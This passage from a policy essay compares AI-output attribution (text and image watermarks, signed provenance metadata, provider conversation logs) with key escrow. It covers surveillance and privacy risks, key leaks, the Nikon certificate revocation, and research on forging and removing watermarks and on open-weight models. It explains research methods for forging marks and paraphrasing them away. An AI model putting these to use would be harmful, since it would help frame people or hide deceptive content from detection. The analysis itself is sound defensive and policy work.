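American law on such searches is unsettled. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police in that case had used a geofence warrant, which covers phones that were near a place at a certain time. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, and courts have not yet settled how the ruling applies to chatbots.

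Government requests for OpenAI user data are growing quickly from a small base. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page. Content means prompts, outputs and files. Account data includes names, email addresses and payment details.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
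|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Both main categories of request grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. The totals are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and they do not show how many requests began with an output rather than a known suspect. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists only two requests for content and 20 for account data in the second half of 2025.

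Private litigants have obtained far larger quantities. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a judge in January 2026 upheld an order requiring the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court rejected that offer and the company's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The sample was random, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported, so most of the people in it presumably had nothing to do with the dispute. In March a magistrate judge in the same case ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's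 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Does a mark add anything to the logs?

A defender of attribution rules can argue that marking the output exposes users to little additional risk, because chatbot companies already see and log every conversation. The warrant to OpenAI supports this argument, since ChatGPT did not watermark text in 2025 and the wording alone was apparently enough to find the account.

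A log can also be better evidence than a watermark, because a long passage that matches a stored output word for word leaves much less room for doubt. OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU with textGrain, its own method. At a 1% false-positive rate, and before any strengthening of the watermark for languages where detection is weaker, the company's detector caught 69% of marked passages in Spanish and 42% in Romanian.

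But the agent in that case knew which company to ask because the suspect had told him. An investigator with an anonymous leaflet would have to guess, unless the text carried a watermark. A watermark would help less now than it would have a few years ago, since Desai and colleagues' results suggest that style alone is now enough to identify the three largest American providers. It would still help with edited text or with companies whose style is less familiar.

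A bigger difference is that the provider holds its records and can delete them, whereas a mark travels with every copy of the content. If a watermark contained an account number, a provider that had long since erased the conversation but kept the customer's details could still identify the author of a pamphlet ten years after it was published.

An account number could also lower the legal barrier to tracing a text. Pfefferkorn argues that American law requires a warrant for prompts and outputs, and OpenAI discloses them only with a warrant or its equivalent. The legal requirement for a name or an email address is lower, and OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) accepts a subpoena, which investigators can usually get without showing probable cause to a judge. Police must have the company search its users' conversations to trace an unmarked text, but they would need only the name on the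 account if the text carried an account number.

The defender's argument is therefore sound for a mark that shows only AI origin, on a service that already keeps logs. It is weak for marks that carry account numbers. It fails for a model that someone runs on their own computer, because no provider sees the conversation, so any mark that identified the user would create a new exposure.

### Which of these is most like escrow

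The conversation log comes closest to an escrow database, but it is more dangerous in one respect, because a thief could read it immediately, whereas someone who stole an escrowed key would still have needed to intercept the messages it opened. The log is also sorted by customer and includes the prompts, which may be more private than anything the chatbot wrote in reply.

A legal order can force a company to keep data it meant to delete, as escrow would have done. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reported that in 2025 the court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. The order had nothing to do with attribution, but it shows that a company can keep a promise to delete data only if the law allows it.

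These logs differ from key escrow in two important ways. Users of encrypted messaging are trying to keep the company from reading their messages, while users of a hosted chatbot have to let the company see what they type. Companies also began keeping these logs for their own purposes, so they can stop unless a law or a court requires them to continue. For example, after geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the American warrants Google received, it changed how it stored users' location history so that it could no longer answer such warrants. An AI provider in Europe could make the same choice, but one in China that supplies unlabelled content could not, because the rule there requires it to keep logs.

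## What happens when a key leaks or a mark is forged

Critics of key escrow based much of their case on how much one stolen secret would unlock. An attribution system has several secrets, and a thief could do something different with each. Someone who copied a chatbot company's conversation logs could read them immediately. The company's watermark key wouldn't give a thief any conversations to read, but the thief could use it to write a threatening letter that the company's own detector would attribute to its chatbot.

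### What a thief could do with each secret

| Stolen secret | Private content | Marks | Users' names | Content already sent or published | What a new key repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow agent's key | Can decrypt any intercepted messages that the key covers | No power over marks, though some systems would allow forged messages | Often visible in the messages | Becomes readable | Future messages only |
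| Watermark key | None | Can test for marks, forge them and check whether an attempt at removal worked | None, if the mark shows only AI origin | Earlier attributions become doubtful | Future outputs only |
| C2PA signing key | None | Can forge signed records | None, by default | Older records stay reliable if they have trusted time-stamps | Most of the damage, if checkers look up revoked certificates |
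| List of which key or number belongs to which account | None | None | Can name accounts, with access to a detector | Becomes traceable | Future outputs only |

Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* advises developers to store their watermark settings securely because others could otherwise replicate the mark. If the settings leak, switching to a new key protects only new content. The provider still needs the old key to check its earlier outputs, and as long as its detector accepts that key, anyone with the leaked key can produce text that passes as one of those outputs.

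Google faces a similar constraint with SynthID-Image. Gowal and colleagues explain that the company can update its detector at any time but cannot change the marks on images already in circulation. It will eventually have to support several versions at once, and later versions may inherit the weaknesses of earlier ones.

Signed metadata is easier to repair. C2PA's security guidance describes using time-stamps to revoke only some of a signer's signatures. If a thief took a key in June, records signed in May could remain valid. A text watermark has no date, so nobody can separate genuine outputs from forgeries this way.

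A stolen list of which account uses which watermark key threatens people's anonymity. In *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested twelve watermarks that carried no message, giving each of up to 16 simulated accounts its own key. Someone with the detectors and the list could still name the right account for at least 96% of outputs. A provider could assign new keys after a theft, but everything its customers had already published would remain traceable. A real service has far more than 16 accounts, which would increase the chance of a false match.

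### How serious is a leaked watermark key?

A leaked watermark key harms privacy much less than a leaked escrow key does. If the mark shows only AI origin, the leak exposes nobody's messages or identity. The provider can announce the theft, which leaves the public roughly where it was before watermarking, without a reliable label. Many uses of a label could tolerate some forgeries. For example, a company that filters AI-written text out of its training data loses little if forged marks cause it to discard a few human-written pages.

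A stolen watermark key, however, can be used to create false evidence against people, whereas a stolen escrow key mainly exposes things they really wrote. If a provider learns that its key was stolen but not when, every positive result from its detector becomes open to question, including results that people have already acted on. A student who lost a degree because of a watermark could reasonably ask the university to reopen the case, whether or not the student had used the chatbot.

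The victims may also differ, because escrow endangers the people who use the escrowed product, while a forged mark can harm someone who has never used an AI system. For example, a photographer's genuine picture of a massacre could test as AI-generated. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the "liar's dividend", the benefit that liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

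The harm from a leaked key or forged mark is small if a platform uses the resulting attribution to add a label, but potentially severe if a court or an employer uses it to punish someone.

### Forging text without stealing the key

A watermark may be forged even if the provider guards its key well. A text watermark has to leave a pattern in text that the provider gives to every customer, and someone who collects enough of that text can learn to imitate the pattern without finding the key. Clipper's designers, by contrast, did not expect anyone to learn a chip's key by listening to encrypted calls.

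Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, counted a forgery as successful only if it was well written and passed a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They succeeded more than 80% of the time against earlier green-list watermarks, but only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text, or 15% when they collected three times as many samples. One reason for the lower rate is that SynthID-Text computes each seed from four preceding tokens, which makes the pattern harder to learn. Their forgeries also left statistical clues that a second test could usually find given enough text.

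Those figures are now too reassuring. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that a different kind of imitation works against sampling-based watermarks, such as SynthID-Text, as well as against green lists.

The most thoroughly tested defence for text uses several keys. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), the provider picks one key at random for each response. The detector tries every key and accepts a text only if exactly one matches. A forger who learns from responses marked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several, which the detector rejects.

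Suppose there are *r* keys, and a forgery triggers each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

*r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*r* − 1)

The forger's chance is highest when *p* = 1/*r*. With four keys, that maximum is 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or 42%. Adding more keys lowers it only slowly, and never below about 37%.

Forgers did worse than that in the experiments. The researchers counted only forgeries containing harmful material that the provider's model would normally refuse to write. With one key and 10,000 samples, 64% to 87% of forgeries succeeded, depending on the watermark and the set of prompts. Four keys cut this to between 15% and 26%. Against a forger who trained a model directly on the marked text, four keys cut the success rate from around 80% to between 1% and 6%. The detector wrongly rejected at most 3% of genuine responses.

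The 42% ceiling holds only if forgers cannot tell which key produced which sample. When the researchers gave them samples labelled by key, success rose to 65%. Forgers who had to sort the samples themselves reached 62% against the weaker of two watermarks. All these tests used green lists with a strong bias and 800-token responses, so they do not show how well the defence would protect Claude or Gemini.

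An honest user can also trigger two keys by pasting parts of two responses into one document, so Aremu, Hussein and their co-authors recommend that such a result prompt a review rather than an accusation.

### Forging images and voices

Image watermarks have been easier to forge. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only one marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking system. It works on marks that software adds after a picture is finished, the method most large companies use. Wang and colleagues also started from a single image, but they studied marks that the generator builds in as it makes the picture.

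A forger can transfer a mark to another picture when the mark has no connection to what the original shows. Wang and colleagues' defence, Tripwire-WM, ties the mark to the picture's content. The system first generates a draft, computes a short summary of its content and hides the summary in the random noise from which it generates the final picture. The detector then compares the summary with the picture. If someone moves the mark from a picture of a cat to one of a riot, the summary still describes a cat, and the detector reports a forgery. A provider that receives such reports can investigate, change its keys or warn platforms, whereas an ordinary detector would label the image unmarked.

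*CHORD* (2026) makes the rule behind the mark harder to learn from samples, and *CSGuard* (2026) ties the mark to a secret matrix that a forger would have to know. *PP-Mark* (2026) tests two older marks without such protection.

| Image mark | Forgeries accepted | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | *PP-Mark* |
| Tree-Ring | 95% | *PP-Mark* |
| Cluster-Mark | 96% | *CHORD* |
| SemBind, an earlier defence | up to 55% | Wang and colleagues |
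| CSGuard | 28% | *CSGuard* |
| Chord | 2% | *CHORD* |
| Tree-Ring with four random keys | 2% | Aremu, Hussein and colleagues |
| Tripwire-WM | at most 1.8% | Wang and colleagues |

The researchers used different attacks, so the table doesn't rank the designs. It does show that forgery is a weakness of particular designs and that better ones can greatly reduce it. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine images. These are all research designs, but according to Gowal and colleagues, Google tries to prevent the same attack in SynthID-Image by training it to make each mark depend on the picture.

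But the best defences were tested against forgers who could not use the detector. Wang and colleagues assume this, as do Aremu, Hussein and their co-authors. A forger with access could keep adjusting a fake until it passed. The EU Code and California's law both require free image detectors, which give forgers that access. Providers can limit how many checks each person makes, but neither the Code nor the law resolves the conflict between letting the public check marks and keeping forgers from practising on the detector.

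Forgery can also fool a detector that has no watermark key. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) examines software trained on examples to recognise fake voices. If the fake examples carry watermarks and the real ones don't, the software learns to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery. It is then more likely to classify a real person's recording as fake if someone adds a watermark, and to accept a fake as real if someone removes its watermark.

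When a mark identifies a person, a forger can frame that person. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) examines a service that marks each customer's images with a secret identifier to prove ownership. An attacker with one of a customer's published images could make other images that appeared to carry her mark, without decoding the identifier. Artists use such marks to protect their work, but if an AI provider put account numbers in its images, a forger could likewise make an image appear to come from another user's account.

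### Nikon's revoked certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need their work to be trusted. On 4 September the company confirmed a fault.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that the Nikon Z6 III would sign a picture from another camera that had no signing certificate. Nikon told reporters that it was investigating. The company called the feature a beta version, although it was available to the public, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted. Nikon soon suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced its notice. Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner,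 and an online checking tool accepted it.

The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service. Later that month Nikon emailed its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, according to the text in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon apologised and promised to announce when the service would resume.

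PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools still accepted the false pictures after the certificate was revoked, because they did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack made a tool perform the check, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. He also showed that other checking sites were still accepting the fakes, as heise online's *Photo news* noted.

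The fault was in the functions around the cryptography, as with Clipper's checksum. Nobody broke the cryptography itself or stole a key. In 2011, however, the security company ElcomSoft did extract the signing key from a camera that used an earlier Nikon authentication system, and it published forged pictures that passed Nikon's own check, according to its *Nikon Image Authentication System* (2011).

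In 2025, photographers who had used the feature honestly lost the proof attached to their pictures. This damage differed from that of an escrow breach, since no photographer's private files leaked. Time-stamps could not restore that proof because the fault had been there since the launch, so there was no earlier period to trust.

Nikon also depended on other people's software to complete the repair, and some developers leave out online checks on purpose. Encypher's checking tool makes no network requests, so that it works offline and always returns the same result for the same inputs. It detects revocation only from evidence already inside the file, so it would miss a certificate that the issuer revoked after the camera signed the picture.

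### More providers and more detectors

Each new participant adds a possible point of failure. Canon, for example, has begun offering news organisations a system that issues certificates, adds time-stamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its cameras (Canon, 2026). Because all C2PA checking tools must recognise the same list of approved certificate authorities, one careless authority can undermine confidence in records well beyond those of its own customers.

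Watermarks are more fragmented. Nemecek and colleagues count about 190 signatories to the EU Code, and each one that watermarks text uses its own scheme and keys. The researchers also warn that after someone edits a file, its signed metadata and text watermark may conflict, and a checker then has to decide which to trust.

More detectors also mean more false alarms. Suppose a newspaper runs a short article through separate detectors from all 95 companies that signed the Code's section for providers, and each detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly attributes the article to its company is 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or 62%. To reduce that chance to 1%, each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. A detector that caught 39% of marked 200-token passages at the 1% rate would catch only about 5% at the lower rate, by the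 bell-curve calculation used for the university essays.

That is a worst case, because not every signatory generates text. But the same arithmetic applies within a single company. Aremu, Hussein and their co-authors point out that a provider that regularly changes its key has to test each text against every past key and correct for the extra chances of error. Changing keys often would limit the damage from a theft but weaken detection.

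The Code's interoperability rule could reduce the number of tests, but it could also spread secrets more widely, depending on which option providers choose. With a common access method or a signpost, which direct each query to the right detector, every company can keep its own key. A shared detector might need the keys, or the detection software, of every company in the group. Its operator would then resemble an escrow agent, since one break-in could let a thief forge every company's marks. Watermarks that anyone can check but only the provider can create would avoid this risk.

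Sharing a watermarking system has risks even when the key stays secret. Gowal and colleagues explain that when Google offers SynthID-Image to another company, that company can compare the same picture with and without the mark, which makes attacks easier. Releasing the software publicly would give more people this access, and could help them attack Google's internal versions if those are similar.

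The complexity argument against escrow therefore partly applies to attribution. Attribution systems are likely to have unexpected flaws, and the Nikon case shows how hard it can be to correct one across many independent tools. But these flaws would mostly produce wrong labels, whereas a flaw in an escrow system could expose the communications of everyone who used it. A badly run detector could, however, leak the documents people submit for checking.

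### What courts and employers can conclude

A watermark's false-positive rate covers only accidental matches and doesn't account for text that somebody deliberately marked to frame another person. An expert could truthfully testify that the chance of an accidental match was one in a million and still be wrong about where the text came from.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested three text watermarks against the Daubert criteria, which American federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The five criteria are testability, peer review, error rate, standards governing the method's use, and general acceptance among specialists. No watermark satisfied more than two of them.

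Error rates were the main difficulty. The detectors missed between 70% and 83% of unaltered marked texts. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts after a language model without a watermark had paraphrased them. The study was small, with 30 marked texts for each method, and used public software rather than Google's own system. Missed marks would usually help a defendant. Detected marks are more worrying for a defendant because, as Tamim and Khan point out, they have several possible explanations. The accused person's chatbot may have written the text, another model may have picked up the pattern by training on marked text, or someone may have forged the mark.

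In an American federal court, the side that offers expert evidence has to show that it is reliable, so a prosecutor who relied on a watermark should expect questions about forgery. Employers and universities do not have to follow the rules of evidence, and they may expect the accused person to explain a positive result, even though she would have little evidence to draw on. Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic will set the threshold for its planned detection service, decide who may use the detector and settle disputes about its results. An employee who disputed a finding would therefore have to rely on the company that produced it.

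An employer can reduce the risk by treating a positive result as a reason to check drafts and editing history. Those records can support an innocent person's account, which the detector alone cannot do.

The provider could also detect a forgery by checking its own records. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting an image as genuine only if it carries the right mark and resembles a fingerprint that the provider stored when it generated the image. Even a forger with the watermark key would usually fail this test, because the provider would have no matching fingerprint on file. But storage costs and false matches grow with the number of fingerprints, so the provider would have to delete old ones, which would end the protection.

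Someone framed with a forged account number would want the provider to search its logs and confirm that her account never produced the text. The provider could not do this if it had deleted the logs, as the EU Code requires once they have served their purpose. Protecting users from false accusations therefore conflicts with protecting their privacy, because it gives providers a reason to keep records that a thief or an official could misuse.

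## Whether people who want to avoid attribution can do so

A forger has to reproduce a provider's mark, but someone who wants to avoid attribution only has to end up without one, which is usually easier. Critics of key escrow made a similar point about encryption. Set out in full, their argument was:

1. An escrow mandate binds only the companies that a government can reach.
2. Strong encryption without escrow is available elsewhere.
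3. Criminals who expect the police to listen will use it.
4. The mandate therefore misses its main targets, while law-abiding users carry the added risk.

Much of this also applies to AI. Governments can enforce rules on the large AI companies, many of which have signed the EU Code, but not on every developer of a downloadable model. Someone who wants to avoid attribution can use a model that adds no mark, or alter the output of a service that does. They also don't need anyone else's cooperation, because people can read an anonymous leaflet without the software that wrote it, whereas an encrypted call requires compatible equipment at both ends.

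It is less certain that offenders will take the trouble to avoid attribution, and the case for a mandate depends heavily on what the mark reveals. Key escrow put every user's private messages at risk. A mark that shows only AI origin does very little harm to an honest user, so requiring it could be worthwhile even if the rule missed most of the serious offenders.

### How much editing a mark survives

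A text watermark survives copying, pasting and conversion to another file format, steps that often strip out signed metadata. Image watermarks usually survive compression.

Rewording does more damage to a text watermark. For *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated answers to five prompts using the public version of SynthID-Text. The detector recognised four of the five originals, but none after another language model had paraphrased or summarised them. Five prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the four originals passed only narrowly, scoring between 0.520 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. The test does show that ordinary reuse can erase a weak mark even when nobody intends to hide anything.

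Some newer designs hold up much better. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) compared five watermarks on paraphrased text at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection ranged from 55% to 91% for text from Llama-2-7B and from 41% to 79% for text from Mistral-7B, both small models. The paper's own method did best on both. It chooses its favoured words according to the meaning of the passage, so a paraphrase tends to preserve more of the pattern.

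Translation has a similar effect to paraphrase. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) reports that earlier attempts to remove watermarks by either method had mixed success, because they often left some of the original wording in place or made the text worse.

Nemecek and his co-authors point out that neither the AI Act nor California's original 2024 text sets a numerical threshold for how robust a mark must be, and that both limit the duty to what is technically feasible. A regulator would therefore struggle to show that a mark was too fragile to comply.

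### A limit on every strong watermark

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better design could solve the problem. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a certain share of the words.

Their result starts from what an evader wants. In a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, used the example of a student who asks a chatbot to write an essay. The student wants an A and does not care about that particular essay. If *x* is the assignment, *y* the marked essay and *Q* a measure of quality, he needs only some unmarked essay *y*′ for which

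*Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*)

The new essay can even make a different argument. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The evader can judge quality. He can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as the original, even if he could not have written either.
- Good answers are plentiful and connected. Small random changes preserve quality often enough that a series of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other, in a reasonable number of steps.

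If both conditions hold, the evader can very probably get an answer without the watermark that is at least as good as the original. He does not need to have the secret key, to know the watermarking method or to have a model as capable as the one that wrote the answer.

The theorem applies to every strong watermark because every detector has to avoid accusing innocent people. If a detector flags 1% of unmarked work, about 99% of the good answers to an assignment must pass as unmarked. After enough changes, the evader's text is in effect a random choice from all the good answers, so its chance of being flagged falls to about 1%. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), a plain-language account of the proof, explains that the detection rate eventually converges on the false-positive rate. A provider that lowers its false-positive rate to protect innocent writers therefore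 also lowers the evader's eventual chance of being flagged.

A designer cannot prevent evasion by limiting the number of good answers. If a mathematics question has only one correct answer in one accepted format, the evader has nothing to change, but the model cannot vary the answer to place a mark either.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea on three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to flag a text even at a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 judged the originals slightly better, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, but that comparison covered only the successful attempts. Edelman and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept that did not work perfectly or very efficiently.

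### How far the theorem holds in practice

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found neither satisfied. They made up to 1,000 successive changes to marked texts, then had language models identify which of two starting texts each result came from. Between them, three models gave the right answer in all 4,555 tests, so the results were far from a random choice among good answers. The best automatic judge of quality was only about 77% accurate when measured against human reviewers. Removing the mark worked 26% of the time on average, and about 10% once people rejected results worse than the originals.

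These results count against the claim that removal is already easy. They do not refute the theorem, which applies only if its assumptions hold. A text can remain recognisable after it has lost its watermark, so the success rates are better evidence than the tracing test. The results date from May 2025. One of the evader's main handicaps was a poor judge of quality, and better language models should make better judges, as Edelman and colleagues predicted in 2023. They added that stronger models do not make watermarks any easier to embed.

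Removal succeeded less often in the 2025 experiments than in the five-prompt test, where every paraphrased answer escaped SynthID-Text. This is probably in part because the 2025 experiments used stronger watermarks. All three change the model's word probabilities, while the form of SynthID-Text that Google uses in Gemini avoids doing so on average. A provider can make removal harder by distorting the output more, but this makes the product worse. The five-prompt test also did not check whether the paraphrases were as good as the originals.

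Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, extended the theory by finding an exact breaking point for watermarks built on a secret string of symbols. If there are *q* possible symbols, a random symbol matches the right one 1/*q* of the time. Once changes have altered a share of

1 − 1/*q*

of the symbols, the string can look just like a random one. Beyond that point, no detector can reliably recognise it without also flagging unmarked content. For a string of bits, *q* is 2 and the limit is one half. The researchers also constructed codes that work at any lower rate of damage, so no better proof could tighten the limit. It applies even when the changes affect each symbol independently, with no coordinated plan.

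They then tested a leading research watermark for images. One routine edit altered about half of its hidden bits and consistently erased the mark without visibly changing the picture. The same edit might not defeat SynthID-Image, which has a different design and which Google trained to withstand common edits. But the result casts doubt on the idea that image watermarks are always safer than text watermarks because images have room for more data. Francati and colleagues think text watermarks may be harder to remove, since erasing one typically requires extensive rewriting that changes the content.

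*CLUE-MARK* (2024) proves that no watermark can recognise all its own images, ignore all others, remain undetectable without the key and survive every change that preserves quality. If nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, replacing one with the other preserves quality, so a perfectly robust detector would have to treat both alike.

None of these results rules out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues thought could still keep AI output out of training data, help trace exact copies, and make cheating or misinformation harder. The theorem also doesn't apply to the provider's records. If the student's chatbot company kept its logs, it would still have the original essay and the account that requested it.

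### Models that need not mark anything

Changing a marked output to avoid attribution takes some effort, but using a model that doesn't mark its outputs takes less. Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to the foreign encryption software that critics of key escrow expected criminals to buy, except that the models are usually free.

Most text watermarks depend on the software that picks each word. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that whoever runs a downloaded model controls that software and can choose not to watermark. To persist, the mark has to be part of the model's parameters. The researchers tested existing methods against four common changes: compressing the parameters, deleting some of them, fine-tuning the model and merging it with another. Most methods survived some changes, but none was durable overall.

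People make such changes for ordinary reasons. A company might fine-tune a model to answer questions about its products, and hobbyists merge models to combine the models' abilities. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. A mark could therefore disappear from many copies without anyone intending to remove it.

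Several groups have since tried to build marks that are harder to remove. Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues (2025), in *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?*, trained two versions of a model together, one to write marked text and the other to recognise it. They had to trade robustness against natural wording and performance. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, also trained the mark and its detector together, and prepared the model for the changes most likely to erase the mark. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a mark that withstands both edits to the text and changes to the model's parameters, with detection close to that of watermarks added during generation.

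OpenStamp, the method that did best on paraphrased text, changes only the model's last layer. This layer multiplies *h*, a list of numbers representing the text so far, by a matrix *U* to give every possible next word a raw score. The developer adds a secret matrix Δ*W* and publishes only the sum, so the scores become

(*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*

The extra term, Δ*Wh*, raises the scores of the favoured words. Any ordinary software that runs the model will then produce marked text.

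The table shows how much marked text the detectors still caught after people had changed the models. It does not rank the methods, because the researchers used different models and texts.

| Tested by | Change to the model | Marked text detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharff and colleagues | Fine-tuning on one subject, tested on that subject | 15–25% | 1% |
| Scharff and colleagues | The same, tested on other subjects | 28–40% | 1% |
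| Xue and colleagues | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues | Equal merge with an unmarked model | 57% | 5% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Compression | 100% | 1% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Training to follow instructions, tested on news text | 100% | 1% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | The same, tested on answers to instructions | 70% | 1% |

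Methods have improved since early 2025. The best earlier methods that Xue and colleagues tested caught 48% of marked text after 300 steps and 23% after 1,500. Scharff and colleagues trained their mark to survive merging and improved detection after one common type of merge by an average of 25 percentage points. But fine-tuning remains a serious weakness, and OpenStamp also weakened when Bakshi and colleagues simulated fine-tuning the model to erase the mark.

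OpenStamp's protection also depends on keeping the original *U* secret, so developers cannot use it on a model whose original weights are already public. Even a perfect version would not affect the unmarked models that people have already downloaded. Unlike with an ordinary watermark, the provider cannot calculate OpenStamp's false-positive rate in advance, because the typical score for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

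A durable mark would still reveal only the model, because everyone who downloads a given release gets the same parameters.

### How widely companies use downloaded models

A report on a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, published on 20 November, found that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, summarises the reasons as low cost, easy customisation and good performance.

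Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much people use these models.

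The two committee chairmen also warn that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider models much harder to trace than Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen are arguing for restrictions, and their examples are companies that volunteered information to investigators. Still, the examples show that unmarked models are good enough for large businesses, so someone who uses one to avoid attribution may lose little in quality.

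Airbnb and DoorDash are not trying to evade attribution, however, and a government can regulate them. A law could require any company that runs an open-weight model for the public to watermark the model's output on its own servers. The chairmen propose a different form of attribution, an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Neither measure would affect a person who runs a model privately. California's duties on websites that offer models would not affect her either, once she has a copy.

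Offenders already use unmarked models. The committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker may have chosen the model for its price or weak safeguards, so the case does not show that criminals are switching models to avoid marks, but those who already use an unmarked model do not need to switch.

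Governments also seem unlikely to suppress the supply of open-weight models. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they want the United States to develop its own open-weight models. If it does, people who want a model without a mark will have more to choose from, unless the new developers build marks in.

### What a mandate can achieve through defaults

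Most people have no reason to avoid a mark, and many who do will not bother. Even the administrator of child abuse sites who was the subject of the first known ChatGPT warrant used a mainstream service, so a default mark could catch many careless offenders.

A mandate can also make marking the default when the market would not. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that marking is in providers' business interests, since it may discourage people from using their products. A company that marks its output when its competitors don't risks losing customers to them. If the law binds all the large services, none of them gains by leaving the mark out, and customers who dislike it have to use a less convenient alternative.

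Marks are useful to platforms and researchers even when some AI-made images lack them. Suppose half of the 1,000 images on a website are AI-made, and 80% of those carry a working mark. The website can label those 400 images. Of the 600 without a label, 100 are AI-made, so a viewer who sees no label can lower their estimate of the probability that an image is AI-made from 50% to about 17%.

But people who want to deceive are the most likely to remove the mark. If 20 of the AI-made images were deliberate fakes and their makers had removed the marks from 18, the website would miss 90% of the fakes while still labelling 80% of AI images overall. A viewer who took the missing label as a sign of authenticity would be more likely to believe those 18, so labels that help with AI images in general could do harm with deliberate fakes, which worry legislators most.

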